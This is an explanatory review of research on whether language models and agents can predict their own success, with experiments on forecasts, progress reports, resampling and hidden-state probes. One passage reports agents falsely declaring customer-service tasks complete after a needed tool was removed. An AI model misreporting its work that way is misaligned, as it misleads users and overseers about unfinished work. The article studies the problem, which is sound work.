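*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) describes three experiments on forecasts. In the first and simplest, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families read 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark and estimated their chance of solving each one in a single attempt. The researchers warned them in the prompt that a later failure would be very costly. The models then did the tasks in separate sessions. The researchers turned off reasoning in the models that had it, because a model that worked out the solution first would be judging an answer instead of making a forecast.

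Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. The more capable models tended to be less overconfident and better at making this distinction only within the Claude family.

The second experiment attached money to the forecasts. A model received nine contract offers in a row, each for one programming task. It earned $1 if it accepted and succeeded, lost $1 if it accepted and failed, and got nothing if it declined. With each decision it stated its chance of success, and it could look back at all its earlier contracts and their results. The tasks came in equal proportions from 271 that every model then in the study could solve and 193 that none could. If $a_S$ is the share of solvable tasks that a model accepts and $a_F$ the share of unsolvable ones, its average profit per contract is

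$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a_S - a_F)$$

Perfect selection would earn 50 cents per contract. A model that accepts every contract earns nothing, even if its forecasts rank the tasks well. It can therefore raise its profit by becoming more selective, without getting better at ranking.

By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profit rose even though the AUROC of its forecasts did not. GPT-4.1 kept accepting offers at almost the same rate and roughly broke even. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, mostly by declining more often. But no model brought its average forecast down to 50%, although the models were prompted to treat earlier failures as a sign of overconfidence.

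Barkan and colleagues found that they could predict nearly all of the models' decisions by assuming that each model accepted contracts when its forecast was above a certain cutoff and declined them when it was below. The cutoffs reflected risk aversion. A model that accepts only above 70%, for example, acts as if losing a dollar were 2.3 times as bad as gaining one is good (0.7/0.3). This is some evidence that the forecasts guide the decisions, but each model wrote its forecast immediately before its decision, in the same reply, and may have just kept the two consistent.

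### Estimates after every tool call

The third experiment tracked forecasts through 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in an existing software project. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, each running a command or some code. It estimated its chance of fixing the problem after every call, and once more after submitting its work but before seeing any test results. The prompt said that accurate estimates mattered more than a successful repair.

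The researchers expected the forecasts to improve as the agents became familiar with each task. In four of ten tests, the final estimate separated successes from failures significantly better than the estimate after the first tool call. Those four used OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning. The estimates didn't improve significantly in the other six tests, which used GPT-5.1 with reasoning and five Claude models.

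The Claude Sonnet models first got better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, but later became worse at this than they were at the start. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve. It rose more slowly on tasks they went on to fail, but kept rising until it caught up. Their average forecast therefore rose as they worked, and they became more overconfident. GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, was the only one that became much less overconfident. The reasoning models did no better than the others, and some did worse.

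Several Sonnet models became significantly better again at telling their successes from their failures when asked about the work they had just submitted. They had received no test results since their last forecast, so the evidence for the better estimate must already have been available during the run. This suggests that their forecasts during the run rose partly because the work was advancing, whether or not it was leading to a correct repair.

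Run length can't explain these results in the way described earlier, because every task contributed exactly one estimate at each step number. If an agent finished early, the researchers carried its last estimate forward. But task difficulty could still explain much of the discrimination, because each model attempted each task only once.

### Before, during and after the same repair

Kaddour and colleagues took their forecasts from a separate agent running on the same model, so they could control what information the forecaster had. They let it read the task and the existing code before the work, the record of the run so far during the work, and the finished patch afterwards. It could never run the code. The table gives the average forecast, followed by the AUROC.

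| When the forecaster was asked | GPT-5.2-Codex (solved 35%) | Gemini 3 Pro (solved 22%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (solved 27%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70%, 0.62 | 99%, 0.53 | 64%, 0.64 |
| A quarter of the way through | 67%, 0.53 | 87%, 0.49 | 58%, 0.62 |
| Halfway | 63%, 0.51 | 80%, 0.64 | 37%, 0.52 |
| Three quarters | 47%, 0.53 | 67%, 0.64 | 17%, 0.52 |
| After the work | 73%, 0.58 | 77%, 0.51 | 61%, 0.55 |
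| After the work, told to find faults | 61%, 0.55 | 62%, 0.57 | 47%, 0.64 |

Seeing the finished patch did not improve discrimination. For all three models, the AUROC was slightly lower after the work than before. With only 100 tasks, the differences are too small to show that seeing the patch made the forecasts worse (for Claude, the margins of error ran from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it). But a reviewer able to judge the finished patch should have done clearly better than one who had only the task and the existing code.

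A finished patch can mislead an agent that is estimating its chance of success. In one task, which involved a web browser's dark mode, an agent that saw the task beforehand gave a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on the exact name of a setting inside Chromium, the software underlying the browser. Another agent saw the finished patch, found its logic sound and gave 82%. The patch failed. The code had looked complete, but the second agent had no way to check the setting's name.

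During the run, Claude's average forecast fell to 17% at the three-quarter mark, below its real success rate, then jumped to 61% for the finished patch. Claude sees the false starts along with the useful work when it forecasts mid-run, but only the patch when it makes the final estimate. Its estimates may depend more on how tidy the material looks than on whether the repair will work.

Telling the reviewer to look for faults lowered its estimates and reduced the calibration error of all three models. GPT's error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 and Claude's from 0.37 to 0.24. Sometimes the instruction led the reviewer to find a real fault. One patch made a plausible one-line repair to the search function of an online library, but it failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success. The fault-finding reviewer gave it 25% after noticing that another part of the program would drop the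 new information before it reached the user.

Lower estimates improve calibration whenever a model is overconfident, so Kaddour and colleagues checked whether the estimates fell further on bad patches than on good ones. For GPT, they fell by 12 points on bad patches and 11 on good ones, so the instruction only made the reviewer more pessimistic about good and bad patches alike. For Gemini the drops were 18 and 5 points, and for Claude 16 and 8. These gaps suggest better judgment, but neither was statistically significant. The more thorough review cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary one.

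Another possible explanation for the overconfidence is self-preference, a tendency of models to favor their own text. To test this, the researchers had GPT and Gemini review each other's patches and their own on 25 tasks. Both reviewers rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher. GPT's estimates averaged 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's averaged 91% for GPT's patches and 72% for its own. The difference therefore probably comes from the patches and not from who wrote them. The estimates were also too high in every combination, so using a different company's model as the reviewer would not have removed the overconfidence.

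### More evidence or more commitment

In the experiment by Barkan and colleagues, Claude made forecasts while doing the repair itself, and they rose during the work. In the one by Kaddour and colleagues, Claude made forecasts as an onlooker reading the record, and they fell. This difference is consistent with the idea that an agent becomes committed to its own approach, but doesn't prove it, because the two experiments also used different versions of Claude, different prompts and different tasks.

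In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer difficult research questions by searching the web and report their confidence at every step. In a separate call, they also showed one of the models the record so far and asked for its forecast. With both methods, the reports were poor at distinguishing eventual successes from failures for most of the run, then improved sharply at the end. On these tasks, the timing of the report mattered more than whether the model gave it while working or in a separate call.

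Averaged over all five models and three sets of questions, the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.60 halfway through a run, still below 0.70 nine-tenths of the way through, and 0.85 at the end. The main prompt asked how likely the next search was to turn up something useful, so most of these reports were not strictly forecasts of final success. Li and colleagues also asked one model about final success, and its answers showed the same trend.

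The agents often dropped one line of search and tried another. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find online, 87% of runs contained at least one such change, with an average of 8.5 per run. Before the last change, confidence had almost no correlation with whether the final answer was right. Within five steps after it, the correlation rose to between 0.3 and 0.5. Question difficulty doesn't explain this pattern, although harder questions led to more changes. For one model, GLM-4.7, the AUROC on the hardest questions alone was 0.49 just before the last change and 0.74 five steps after it. Before the last change, the agent was reporting on an approach it would later abandon, and nobody can tell during a run which change will be the last.

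Halfway forecasts were more informative on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. The three models tested there had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78. Only half of the runs contained a change of direction. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because commands alter files, so early work limits what the agent can do later, whereas a web search does not change any files. The agent also sees whether its commands worked, and the reviewers of finished patches did not have that kind of feedback.

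These results suggest that more work improves an agent's forecast when it produces evidence that could show the approach is wrong, such as an error message or a web page that doesn't match the question. An agent that only generates more of its own text gains little evidence. All of these experiments used models from before the second half of 2026, so they don't show whether the newest models make better use of such evidence.

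Halfway reports were a poor guide to which web research runs to abandon. Overall, 62% of the runs failed. If every run with a stated confidence below 80% at the halfway point had been stopped, 68% of the stopped runs would have been ones that failed, barely better than the 62% expected from stopping runs at random. At the end of the run, 95% of those below the same cutoff had failed, but they made up only 46% of all failures.

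Li and colleagues then compared two ways of acting on low confidence. One made the agent pause and rethink its plan whenever its confidence dropped during the run. The other let the agent finish and, if its final confidence was below 90%, restarted it with a note that the previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave more correct answers with both models and on all three sets of questions.

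An agent's behavior may be a better guide than its reports when deciding whether to stop a run early. In a small trial on BrowseComp, a second model checked GLM-4.7's runs for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches. At the halfway point, the second model's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. By the end, GLM-4.7's confidence was the better signal, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81 for the second model.

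### Training an agent to predict the outcome

Forecasts might also improve if training rewarded them for being right about the whole task. Earlier training methods mostly rewarded confidence that matched the correctness of a single answer or step, but an agent can take many reasonable steps in a run that fails. Hathidara instead trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to state at each step $t$ a confidence $c_t$ close to

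$$P(Y = 1 \mid h_t)$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the run eventually succeeds and $h_t$ is everything that has happened so far.

The agent attempted each training task six times, and every step took its label from the outcome of its run. The main reward for a confidence report was $1-(c_t-Y)^2$, the Brier score turned around so that higher is better. In a run that fails, a report of 70% earns 0.51 and a report of 20% earns 0.96. As with any proper scoring rule, the agent does best on average by stating the true chance. The training method, called group relative policy optimization, compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task. It reinforces a step according to

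$$A = (Y - \bar{Y}) + (r - \bar{r})$$

where $r$ is the reward for the step's report and the bars mark averages over the six attempts. The agent thus learns from the same runs both to succeed and to predict its success.

Hathidara trained four versions on ALFWorld, with small additions to the reward that kept the reports from bunching together or at the ends of the scale. The versions differed little in how often they completed tasks, at 19% to 20%, about the same as before training. Their confidence reports changed much more:

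| Confidence reports on ALFWorld | Before training | After training, four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (ECE), all steps | 0.42 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| Pooled AUROC, first step | 0.56 | 0.64 to 0.70 |
| Pooled AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Between-task AUROC, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Within-task AUROC, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |
| Depth-matched within-task AUROC, all steps | 0.63 | 0.61 to 0.69 |

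The large drop in calibration error is the least impressive of these changes, because an agent can achieve most of it by learning that it usually fails. Failed runs last longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs, and average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

The improvement at the first step is more useful. Before training, when the researcher removed the randomness from the agent's output, its first-step forecast was exactly a 50% chance of success on each of 64 test tasks. After training, the agent could partly rank the tasks by its chance of success before it received any response from the environment. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 49% belonged to successful runs before training, compared with between 56% and 66% after.

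Most of this gain disappears once task difficulty is held constant. On ALFWorld, no version became significantly better at telling a successful attempt from a failed attempt at the same task. The before-and-after comparison covered only 7 to 13 tasks, so it could have missed a modest improvement. On this evidence, the training helps someone decide which tasks to give the agent, but not when to abandon an attempt.

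In separate tests, the model learned from recorded runs instead of its own live attempts. In WebShop, a simulated online store, its pooled AUROC rose from 0.46 to 0.85. A formula that used only the step number and output length reached 0.80, but the model's reports contained information beyond those two quantities. After a statistical correction for both, the reports still had an AUROC of 0.81 in WebShop, 0.63 in ALFWorld and 0.68 in TextWorld. The corrected figures for the untrained model were all close to 0.5. These tests couldn't control for task difficulty because each task had only one recorded run.

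The only sign that an agent can learn to judge its own attempts comes from live training on TextWorld, a collection of text adventure games. On tasks that could be compared before and after training, the within-task AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but there was no gain over the whole run. This evidence is weak because the trained agent's within-task AUROC over the first three steps was only 0.51, while an agent rewarded for stating its confidence in the right format, but not for accuracy, reached 0.52.

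## Statements about how close a solution is

A remark such as "almost there" or "80% done" could mean that the model is close to the end of its text, to the answer it will eventually give, or to a correct answer. A run can be near one of these and far from another. Unlike a forecast, such a remark can't be checked against the outcome of the run, because it is unclear which meaning applies.

Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on a geometry problem and ends with a wrong answer. If it continued from token 2,000 in 100 separate runs, 10 would reach the correct answer. At token 4,000, the model wrongly assumes that two lines are parallel, and from then on almost every continuation leads to the same wrong answer. By token 9,500, only 1 continuation in 100 would be correct. A report of "95% done" at that point would be accurate about the length of the text, but the model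 would be further from a correct answer than it was at token 2,000.

A model can also keep writing after it has found the correct answer. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) describes a model that derived the correct answer within 500 tokens and then wrote another 452.

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) gives separate probabilities for a correct finish, an incorrect finish, and no finish within a token limit. A progress bar based on length can't distinguish a correct finish from an incorrect one.

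### Predicting the position in the text

The most direct attempt to give reasoning models a progress bar measures closeness to the end of the text. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, borrowed their definition from research on search algorithms, where progress is the share of the total search that a program has completed. For a partial reasoning trace of $k$ tokens, this becomes

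$$\text{progress} = \frac{k}{k + \text{tokens still to come}}$$

Whether the answer is correct plays no part in the definition.

The researchers first tested whether a model's internal activations contain its relative position in a trace. Three small open models, DeepScaleR-1.5B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, each answered about 25,000 mathematics questions, writing one trace per question. The researchers divided every trace into ten equal parts and labeled each token with the part it fell in. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict this label from the model's hidden state, the list of numbers one layer computes at that token. Researchers also train probes to predict correctness, but this one predicts only position.

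Random guessing would pick the right part 10% of the time. The best probe for each model was right between 30% and 36% of the time, and for Qwen3-4B it was off by about one part on average. On traces longer than 16,000 tokens, which weren't in the training data, accuracy fell to between 14% and 25%. A probe could achieve much of this accuracy by combining the token's position with the usual length of a trace, as Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues acknowledge, so the result doesn't show that the models track how much of the problem they have solved.

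The researchers then trained the models to print a percentage while reasoning. They split traces written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, into short segments and inserted a number from 0 to 100 after each one, equal to the percentage of the text completed so far. During training, they gave the marker tokens five times the weight of other tokens. Because the markers came at fairly regular intervals, a model could have learned to add the same amount each time. To discourage this, the researchers hid earlier markers at random in one version of the training, up to half of them by the end.

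They scored the reports by mean absolute error, the average distance between the reported progress $\hat{p}_i$ and the actual position $g_i$ in the finished trace:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\hat{p}_i - g_i|$$

Qwen3-4B trained with hidden markers gave the most accurate reports, which were off by an average of 16.1 percentage points on three sets of mathematics problems. Without the hidden markers, its average error was 23.1 points. A program that always printed "50%" would be off by about 25 points if the reports came at even intervals.

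A fairer comparison is with a baseline that uses only the position in the text. One such baseline divides the current token count by the average length of the model's traces on that set of problems. Another extrapolates from the model's last report. If the model printed 40% at token 4,000, the implied total is 10,000 tokens, so the baseline gives 50% at token 5,000 without using anything the model wrote in between. The table compares both baselines with the models trained with hidden markers.

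| Mean absolute error | Model's reports | Average length | Last report extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 0.162 | 0.238 | 0.168 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | 0.281 | 0.226 | 0.291 |
| Qwen3-4B, BBEH puzzles | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.157 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, BBEH puzzles | 0.256 | 0.031 | 0.260 |

(The figures for DeepScaleR conflict. Its error on mathematics is 0.295 in the study's main results and 0.218 in the comparison with the baselines.)

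On mathematics, Qwen3-4B's reports were clearly more accurate than a baseline based on average length, so they contained some information about the particular trace. But extrapolating from its previous report was nearly as accurate as using its new one, so updating added almost nothing. Its error hardly changed when the researchers removed its earlier reports from the text, so it wasn't merely copying them. Qwen3-0.6B did worse than both the average-length baseline and a constant estimate of 50%.

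BBEH (BIG-Bench Extra Hard) is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from which the researchers took 1,000 logic, spatial and ordering puzzles. On these puzzles, guessing the average length for every trace was far more accurate than either model. This baseline's error of 0.031 is possible only if nearly all the traces had about the same length, as they would if many ran into a length limit. The baseline has an unfair advantage, because the researchers computed the average from the finished traces of the same test.

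The BBEH results also show that a model can report fairly accurately how close it is to the end of its text without being close to a correct answer. Qwen3-4B solved 58% of the mathematics problems, averaged over the three sets, but only 1.8% of the BBEH puzzles, yet its progress reports were about equally accurate on both.

### Why no single percentage is true

Part of the error is unavoidable because the remaining length is partly random. A model picks each token by chance from a set of likely ones, so the same partial trace can continue in many ways. After 3,000 tokens, one continuation might add 1,000 more and another 3,000. The model would be 75% done in the first case and 50% done in the second, and when it reports its progress, the length of the continuation has not yet been determined.

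To measure this ambiguity, Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues cut 500 traces at six points each and sampled eight continuations from every cut, which made 24,000 continuations per model. For each continuation $\ell$ from cut $i$, they calculated the progress $g_{i,\ell}$ that the cut turned out to represent. They then took the average distance from the mean of the eight values, $\bar{g}_i$:

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{8N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{8}|g_{i,\ell}-\bar{g}_i|$$

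where $N$ is the number of cuts. The result was 0.027 for Qwen3-4B, 0.059 for DeepScaleR and 0.065 for Qwen3-0.6B. Randomness therefore seems to explain only about 3 of the 16 points by which Qwen3-4B's reports were off. The comparison is rough, because the continuations came from the models before the progress training and from only one of the three sets of mathematics problems.

### Estimates of the work that remains

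Larger models also misjudge how much work is left. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on box-pushing puzzles, questions that required a search, software repairs and managing a simulated warehouse. The researchers recorded each run without interruption, replayed it up to each step, and asked the same model to give a range for how many more tokens the task would take or, for the warehouse, how much more money, time and storage space. The model could also declare the task impossible.

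In all 20 combinations of model and task, the estimates were too low more often than too high. On the software repairs that succeeded, the stated range contained the true remaining resource use between 6.5% and 44.3% of the time, depending on the model. For the warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the estimates with a straight-line extrapolation of resource use so far. The models' estimates were more accurate than extrapolation for storage space, especially early in a run, but extrapolation was often as accurate for money.

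In failed runs, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time, even after 60% of the budget was gone. This rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Declarations that a task was impossible were useful. Stopping each run at the first one would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

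Agents can also report too little progress. In customer-service tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 tagged the stage of the task correctly in at least 87% of messages before their first action and after completion, but in only 6% to 12% of messages in between. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the incorrect mid-task tags named a stage the agent had already left. GPT-6 Astra tagged every mid-task message correctly once the researchers removed some formatting around its tags, but it recognized a completed task only 48% of the time.

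Wang and colleagues also altered some scripted tasks by taking away a tool that the agent still needed and assigning the unfinished step to another system. The amount of work done stayed the same, but false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. "Completed" may have come to mean that the agent had nothing left to do, even though the customer's request was unfinished.

### Measuring closeness by resampling

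The continuations that show how much text remains can also show which answer a run is heading for. A researcher cuts a trace at some point, has the model continue from there many times, and counts how many continuations reach a given answer. If $n$ continuations from cut $k$ end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the closeness to an answer $a$ is

$$C_k(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

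When $a$ is the original run's answer, this measures the model's commitment to it. When $a$ is the correct answer, it measures the chance of success from that point. With 16 continuations, the standard error can be as high as 12.5 percentage points, so small changes from one cut to the next may be sampling noise.

Hou and Tang (2026) used this method in *Many Solutions, One Answer* on puzzles that assign five items to five places under a list of exclusions. Each puzzle had four or six valid solutions. For three open models, they took one valid response to each of 24 puzzles, cut its reasoning at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, and sampled 16 continuations from each cut. On puzzles with six solutions, the median commitment first reached 90% at the 70% mark for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, and at the 80% mark for gpt-oss-20b. On puzzles with four solutions, it first reached 90% at the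 50%, 40% and 80% marks for the three models in the same order.

Commitment rose faster around the first sentence that made a guess, such as "Suppose E4 = V2". Between the last cut before this sentence and the first cut after it, commitment rose by 18 points for Olmo, 11 for gpt-oss-20b and 44 for Qwen3-1.7B. Some of that increase would have occurred over any stretch of the same length.

The experiment measures commitment to an answer, not correctness. Every response that Hou and Tang cut short had originally ended in a valid solution, so there were no failed responses to compare them with. A continuation that reached a different valid solution lowered the commitment score.

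It takes less work to cut the trace and ask for an answer immediately, as *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) did after every sentence. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) used a similar method with two small models on GSM8K, a set of simple math word problems. After the first step, the models could give fewer than 4% of the correct answers, and accuracy then rose gradually. On routine problems like these, the position in the trace is a reasonable guide to how close the model is to the answer.

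But an answer that looks settled may still change. *VERS* (2026), a study of ways to steer reasoning models, asked a model for its current answer after each paragraph and treated the answer as settled once four in a row agreed, typically after about 540 tokens. On 387 questions, the settled answer was right 39.5% of the time, while letting the model continue thinking normally raised accuracy to about 53%. At least one run in eight must therefore have changed its answer after it appeared settled. Making the model stop thinking and write out its answer was enough to raise accuracy to 49%.

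Correct answers seem to be more stable. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) examined 379 points at which a small model had the correct answer to a mathematics problem, and sampled four continuations from each. In 348 cases, all four kept the answer. But at 12 of the 379 points, the original run later ended with a wrong answer. New continuations from those 12 points kept the correct answer only 48% of the time, compared with 98% from the other points. Checking only the current answer would not have distinguished the two groups, because it was correct in both.

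A model's commitment to an answer is therefore some evidence that the answer is correct. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) uses this by cutting off a finished trace partway and regenerating the rest, because the original answer is more likely to reappear if it was correct. But a model can also repeat the same mistake every time, so an answer that consistently reappears can still be wrong.

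### Remarks such as "almost there"

Models also comment unprompted on how close they are to a solution, and no published study seems to have checked these comments against what happened next. Wang and colleagues looked for earlier benchmarks that check reports of remaining work against the state of the task and found none. Their own agents tagged messages only because the prompt told them to. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) lists "We are there!" among the least probable sentences in models' output, but it ranks sentences by probability, not by whether they were true.

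*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) comes closer, using 500 traces from five open models to predict whether an answer was correct from the kinds of passage in the trace, such as reading, answering and verifying. Traces with correct answers more often had explicit checking near the beginning and the end. *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving* (2026) applied a similar method to single utterances by people solving matchstick puzzles, so a comparable study of models' remarks should be feasible.

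Resampling would measure whether remarks such as "almost there" are a sign of a nearby solution. A researcher would collect many traces, including failed ones, and find every such remark. They would cut each trace just before the remark, sample continuations and count how many reached a correct answer. They would then do the same at points equally far into other attempts at the same problem that had no such remark there. The remarks would be a sign of a nearby solution only if continuations from just before them succeeded clearly more often than continuations from the comparison points.

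The continuations would also show what the model was close to. If they were short and mostly gave the same wrong answer, then a model that wrote "almost there" would have been close to the end of its text and to its own answer, but not to the solution.

The trace has to be cut before the remark because a model continues from what it has already written, and the words "almost there" might make it stop sooner. A second set of continuations, starting just after the remark, would measure that effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) offers a further check, which resamples a trace from a chosen sentence and counts the rounds before the sentence's content disappears. A remark that disappeared in the first round would probably have been a chance choice of words.

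Such a test is practical for small models on mathematics problems. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues sampled 24,000 continuations from each model, which took between 3 and 16 hours. For agents, the researcher would also have to restore every file and database to its state at the cut. In an eleven-day project like the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, testing a remark made a minute before the finish would take little compute, but testing a hopeful remark from the second day could mean rerunning most of the project for every continuation.

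## What the model registers internally and what it says

Resampling shows how close a run is to an answer without examining the model's internals, but it requires many extra runs. The model's activations might already contain some of this information when it writes "almost there" or "90% sure". In that case, its reports are bad because it expresses the information poorly, and better training could improve them. If the information is missing, no change to the reports will make them distinguish good runs from bad ones.

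### Predicting correctness from a hidden state

The probes described earlier predicted a token's position in the trace. Researchers can train the same kind of classifier to predict whether the final answer will be correct. They let a model work through many problems with known answers, save the hidden state $h$ at a chosen point in each trace, and label it 1 if the answer turned out right and 0 if it turned out wrong. The probe then computes

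$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where $w$ contains one weight for each number in $h$. Training adjusts the weights and the constant $b$ until $\hat{p}$ is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The model itself stays the same, and the test uses problems that the probe has not seen.

A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information about correctness, but not that the model uses it. The probe also learns from thousands of graded answers, whereas a model that has to state its confidence as a percentage usually gets no such record of its own results.

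David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, tested how early a probe can predict the outcome. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, attempted 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty. It solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. David trained probes at ten points in the traces, from the 4th token to the 512th, where generation stopped.

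The probe had an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens, while the best predictor based on trace length and next-token uncertainty reached 0.59 after eight. David concludes that models "internally track their own progress".

Much of the probe's AUROC of 0.84 reflects the difficulty of the problems. Given the two success rates, a rule based only on whether a problem came from the easy or the hard half would have an AUROC of 0.77. The probe picked up something beyond this split, since its AUROC was 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half. But each problem had only one trace, so the experiment can't show whether the probe distinguishes a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same problem.

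Traces were limited to 512 tokens, and 566 of them reached the limit. The success rates imply about 620 failures, so many of the failures may be traces that ran out of tokens before giving an answer. If so, the probe was partly predicting which problems need long solutions.

The results don't fit the claim about progress well. During a run, the model makes discoveries and mistakes that affect its chance of success, so a signal that tracked progress should predict the outcome better late in the trace than early. Within each difficulty group, the AUROC rose somewhat by the 32nd token, to 0.84 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones, but David describes the probe's accuracy as nearly constant along the trace. Because the signal predicts the outcome almost as well after a few words as after several hundred, it looks more like an early forecast based mostly on the problem itself.

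David also suggests that the model often recognizes a failing path but can't correct it. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the probe trained on the outcomes, rather than the model itself, identified the failing runs.

### Teaching a model to state the probe's value

A probe can rank answers well and still give misleading percentages. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, therefore compared the calibration of a probe with that of the stated number. Two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, answered 1,000 questions from each of four factual question sets, ten times per question. The probe used the hidden state at the last token before the answer, when the reasoning was complete. It learned from 10,000 other questions in one of the sets, TriviaQA, and the researchers applied it to the remaining three without adjustment. These are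 the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Question set | Share correct | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

Accuracy was 46 points lower on EntityQuestions than on TriviaQA. The probe's average fell by about as much, while the stated confidence remained far too high. Some of the probe's advantage comes from its graded examples, which could also be used to rescale the stated numbers. But the probe also ranked the answers better, an advantage that rescaling could not remove. Its AUROC on EntityQuestions was 0.91, compared with 0.81 for the stated confidence.

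Running a probe requires access to the model's activations, so Xi and colleagues trained the model to state the probe's value in its responses. They sampled 20 responses to each training question, scored each response with the probe, and replaced every mention of the stated confidence with the probe's score. They left the reasoning and the answer unchanged. In one response, the model had named York as the first British city to be European City of Culture (it was Glasgow) and stated a confidence of 85. The probe scored this answer 66, so the researchers changed the 85 to 66. A second model filtered out responses whose wording no longer suited the new number, and the researchers trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on the rest.

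Training reduced the model's ECE from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA, and its average ECE on the three unfamiliar sets from 0.542 to 0.113. Training without the probe's replacement values left calibration nearly as bad as before, so the improvement came from those values. For factual questions, this is good evidence that the original model contained usable information about its chance of being right, but its stated confidence reflected that information poorly.

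The model had learned to express mostly which questions it could answer. Among responses to the same question, the probe's AUROC was only 0.65 for Qwen3-14B and 0.64 for Ministral-3-8B. When Xi and colleagues used the probe to choose the best of several answers, it did about as well as a majority vote. In a variant of the training, they gave every response to a question the average of those responses' probe values. This discarded any differences between the responses, yet the ECE on unfamiliar sets fell further, to 0.099.

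Hard reasoning problems may not have such a signal to express. Whether a model can name the first British City of Culture depends largely on whether it has learned the fact. A long derivation can fail at one step that looks as sound as the others, and a hidden state may contain no trace of the error. When applied to the mathematics problems of MATH-500, the trivia-trained probe still ranked answers usefully, but its values no longer matched how often the answers were correct. The probe also works only once the reasoning is complete, so these results don't show whether a hidden state halfway through contains information about how the run will end.

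### The delegation game

Psychologists can't ask a monkey how sure it is, so they let it skip trials and observe which ones it skips. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this method to language models with a game in which a model can leave a question to a teammate.

The model first takes a test alone. Ackerman records which answers are right and, where the provider reveals them, the probabilities the model computes for the answer options. The game comes later, in a new prompt that begins with a record of 50 other questions, showing the model's answers and whether the teammate got each question right. For each new question, the model either answers or delegates to the teammate, without ever having to state its confidence. The aim is to get as many correct answers as possible for the team.

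Suppose the model would get 50 of 100 questions right, and its teammate would get 40% of any selection right. If the model answers every question itself, it scores 50. If it knew exactly which questions it would get wrong, it could delegate those 50, and the teammate would get 20 of them right, for a total score of 70. Delegating at random gives a score between 40 and 50.

To see whether models delegate the questions they find hard, Ackerman compares each decision with the result of the earlier test. Where the option probabilities $p_k$ are available, he also uses their entropy,

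$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one option and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. A question can also look hard for reasons that have nothing to do with this particular model. The analysis therefore controls for features such as topic, length and human difficulty ratings. For models with available probabilities, it also controls for the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

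Even with these controls, most of the newer models delegated more often on questions they had failed. The relationship was weak, with partial correlations of at most 0.3 out of a possible 1. When delegation was compared with entropy instead of correctness, the best model's partial correlation was nearly 0.5. The tests covered models released between early 2024 and August 2025, and the newer ones did better on most question sets.

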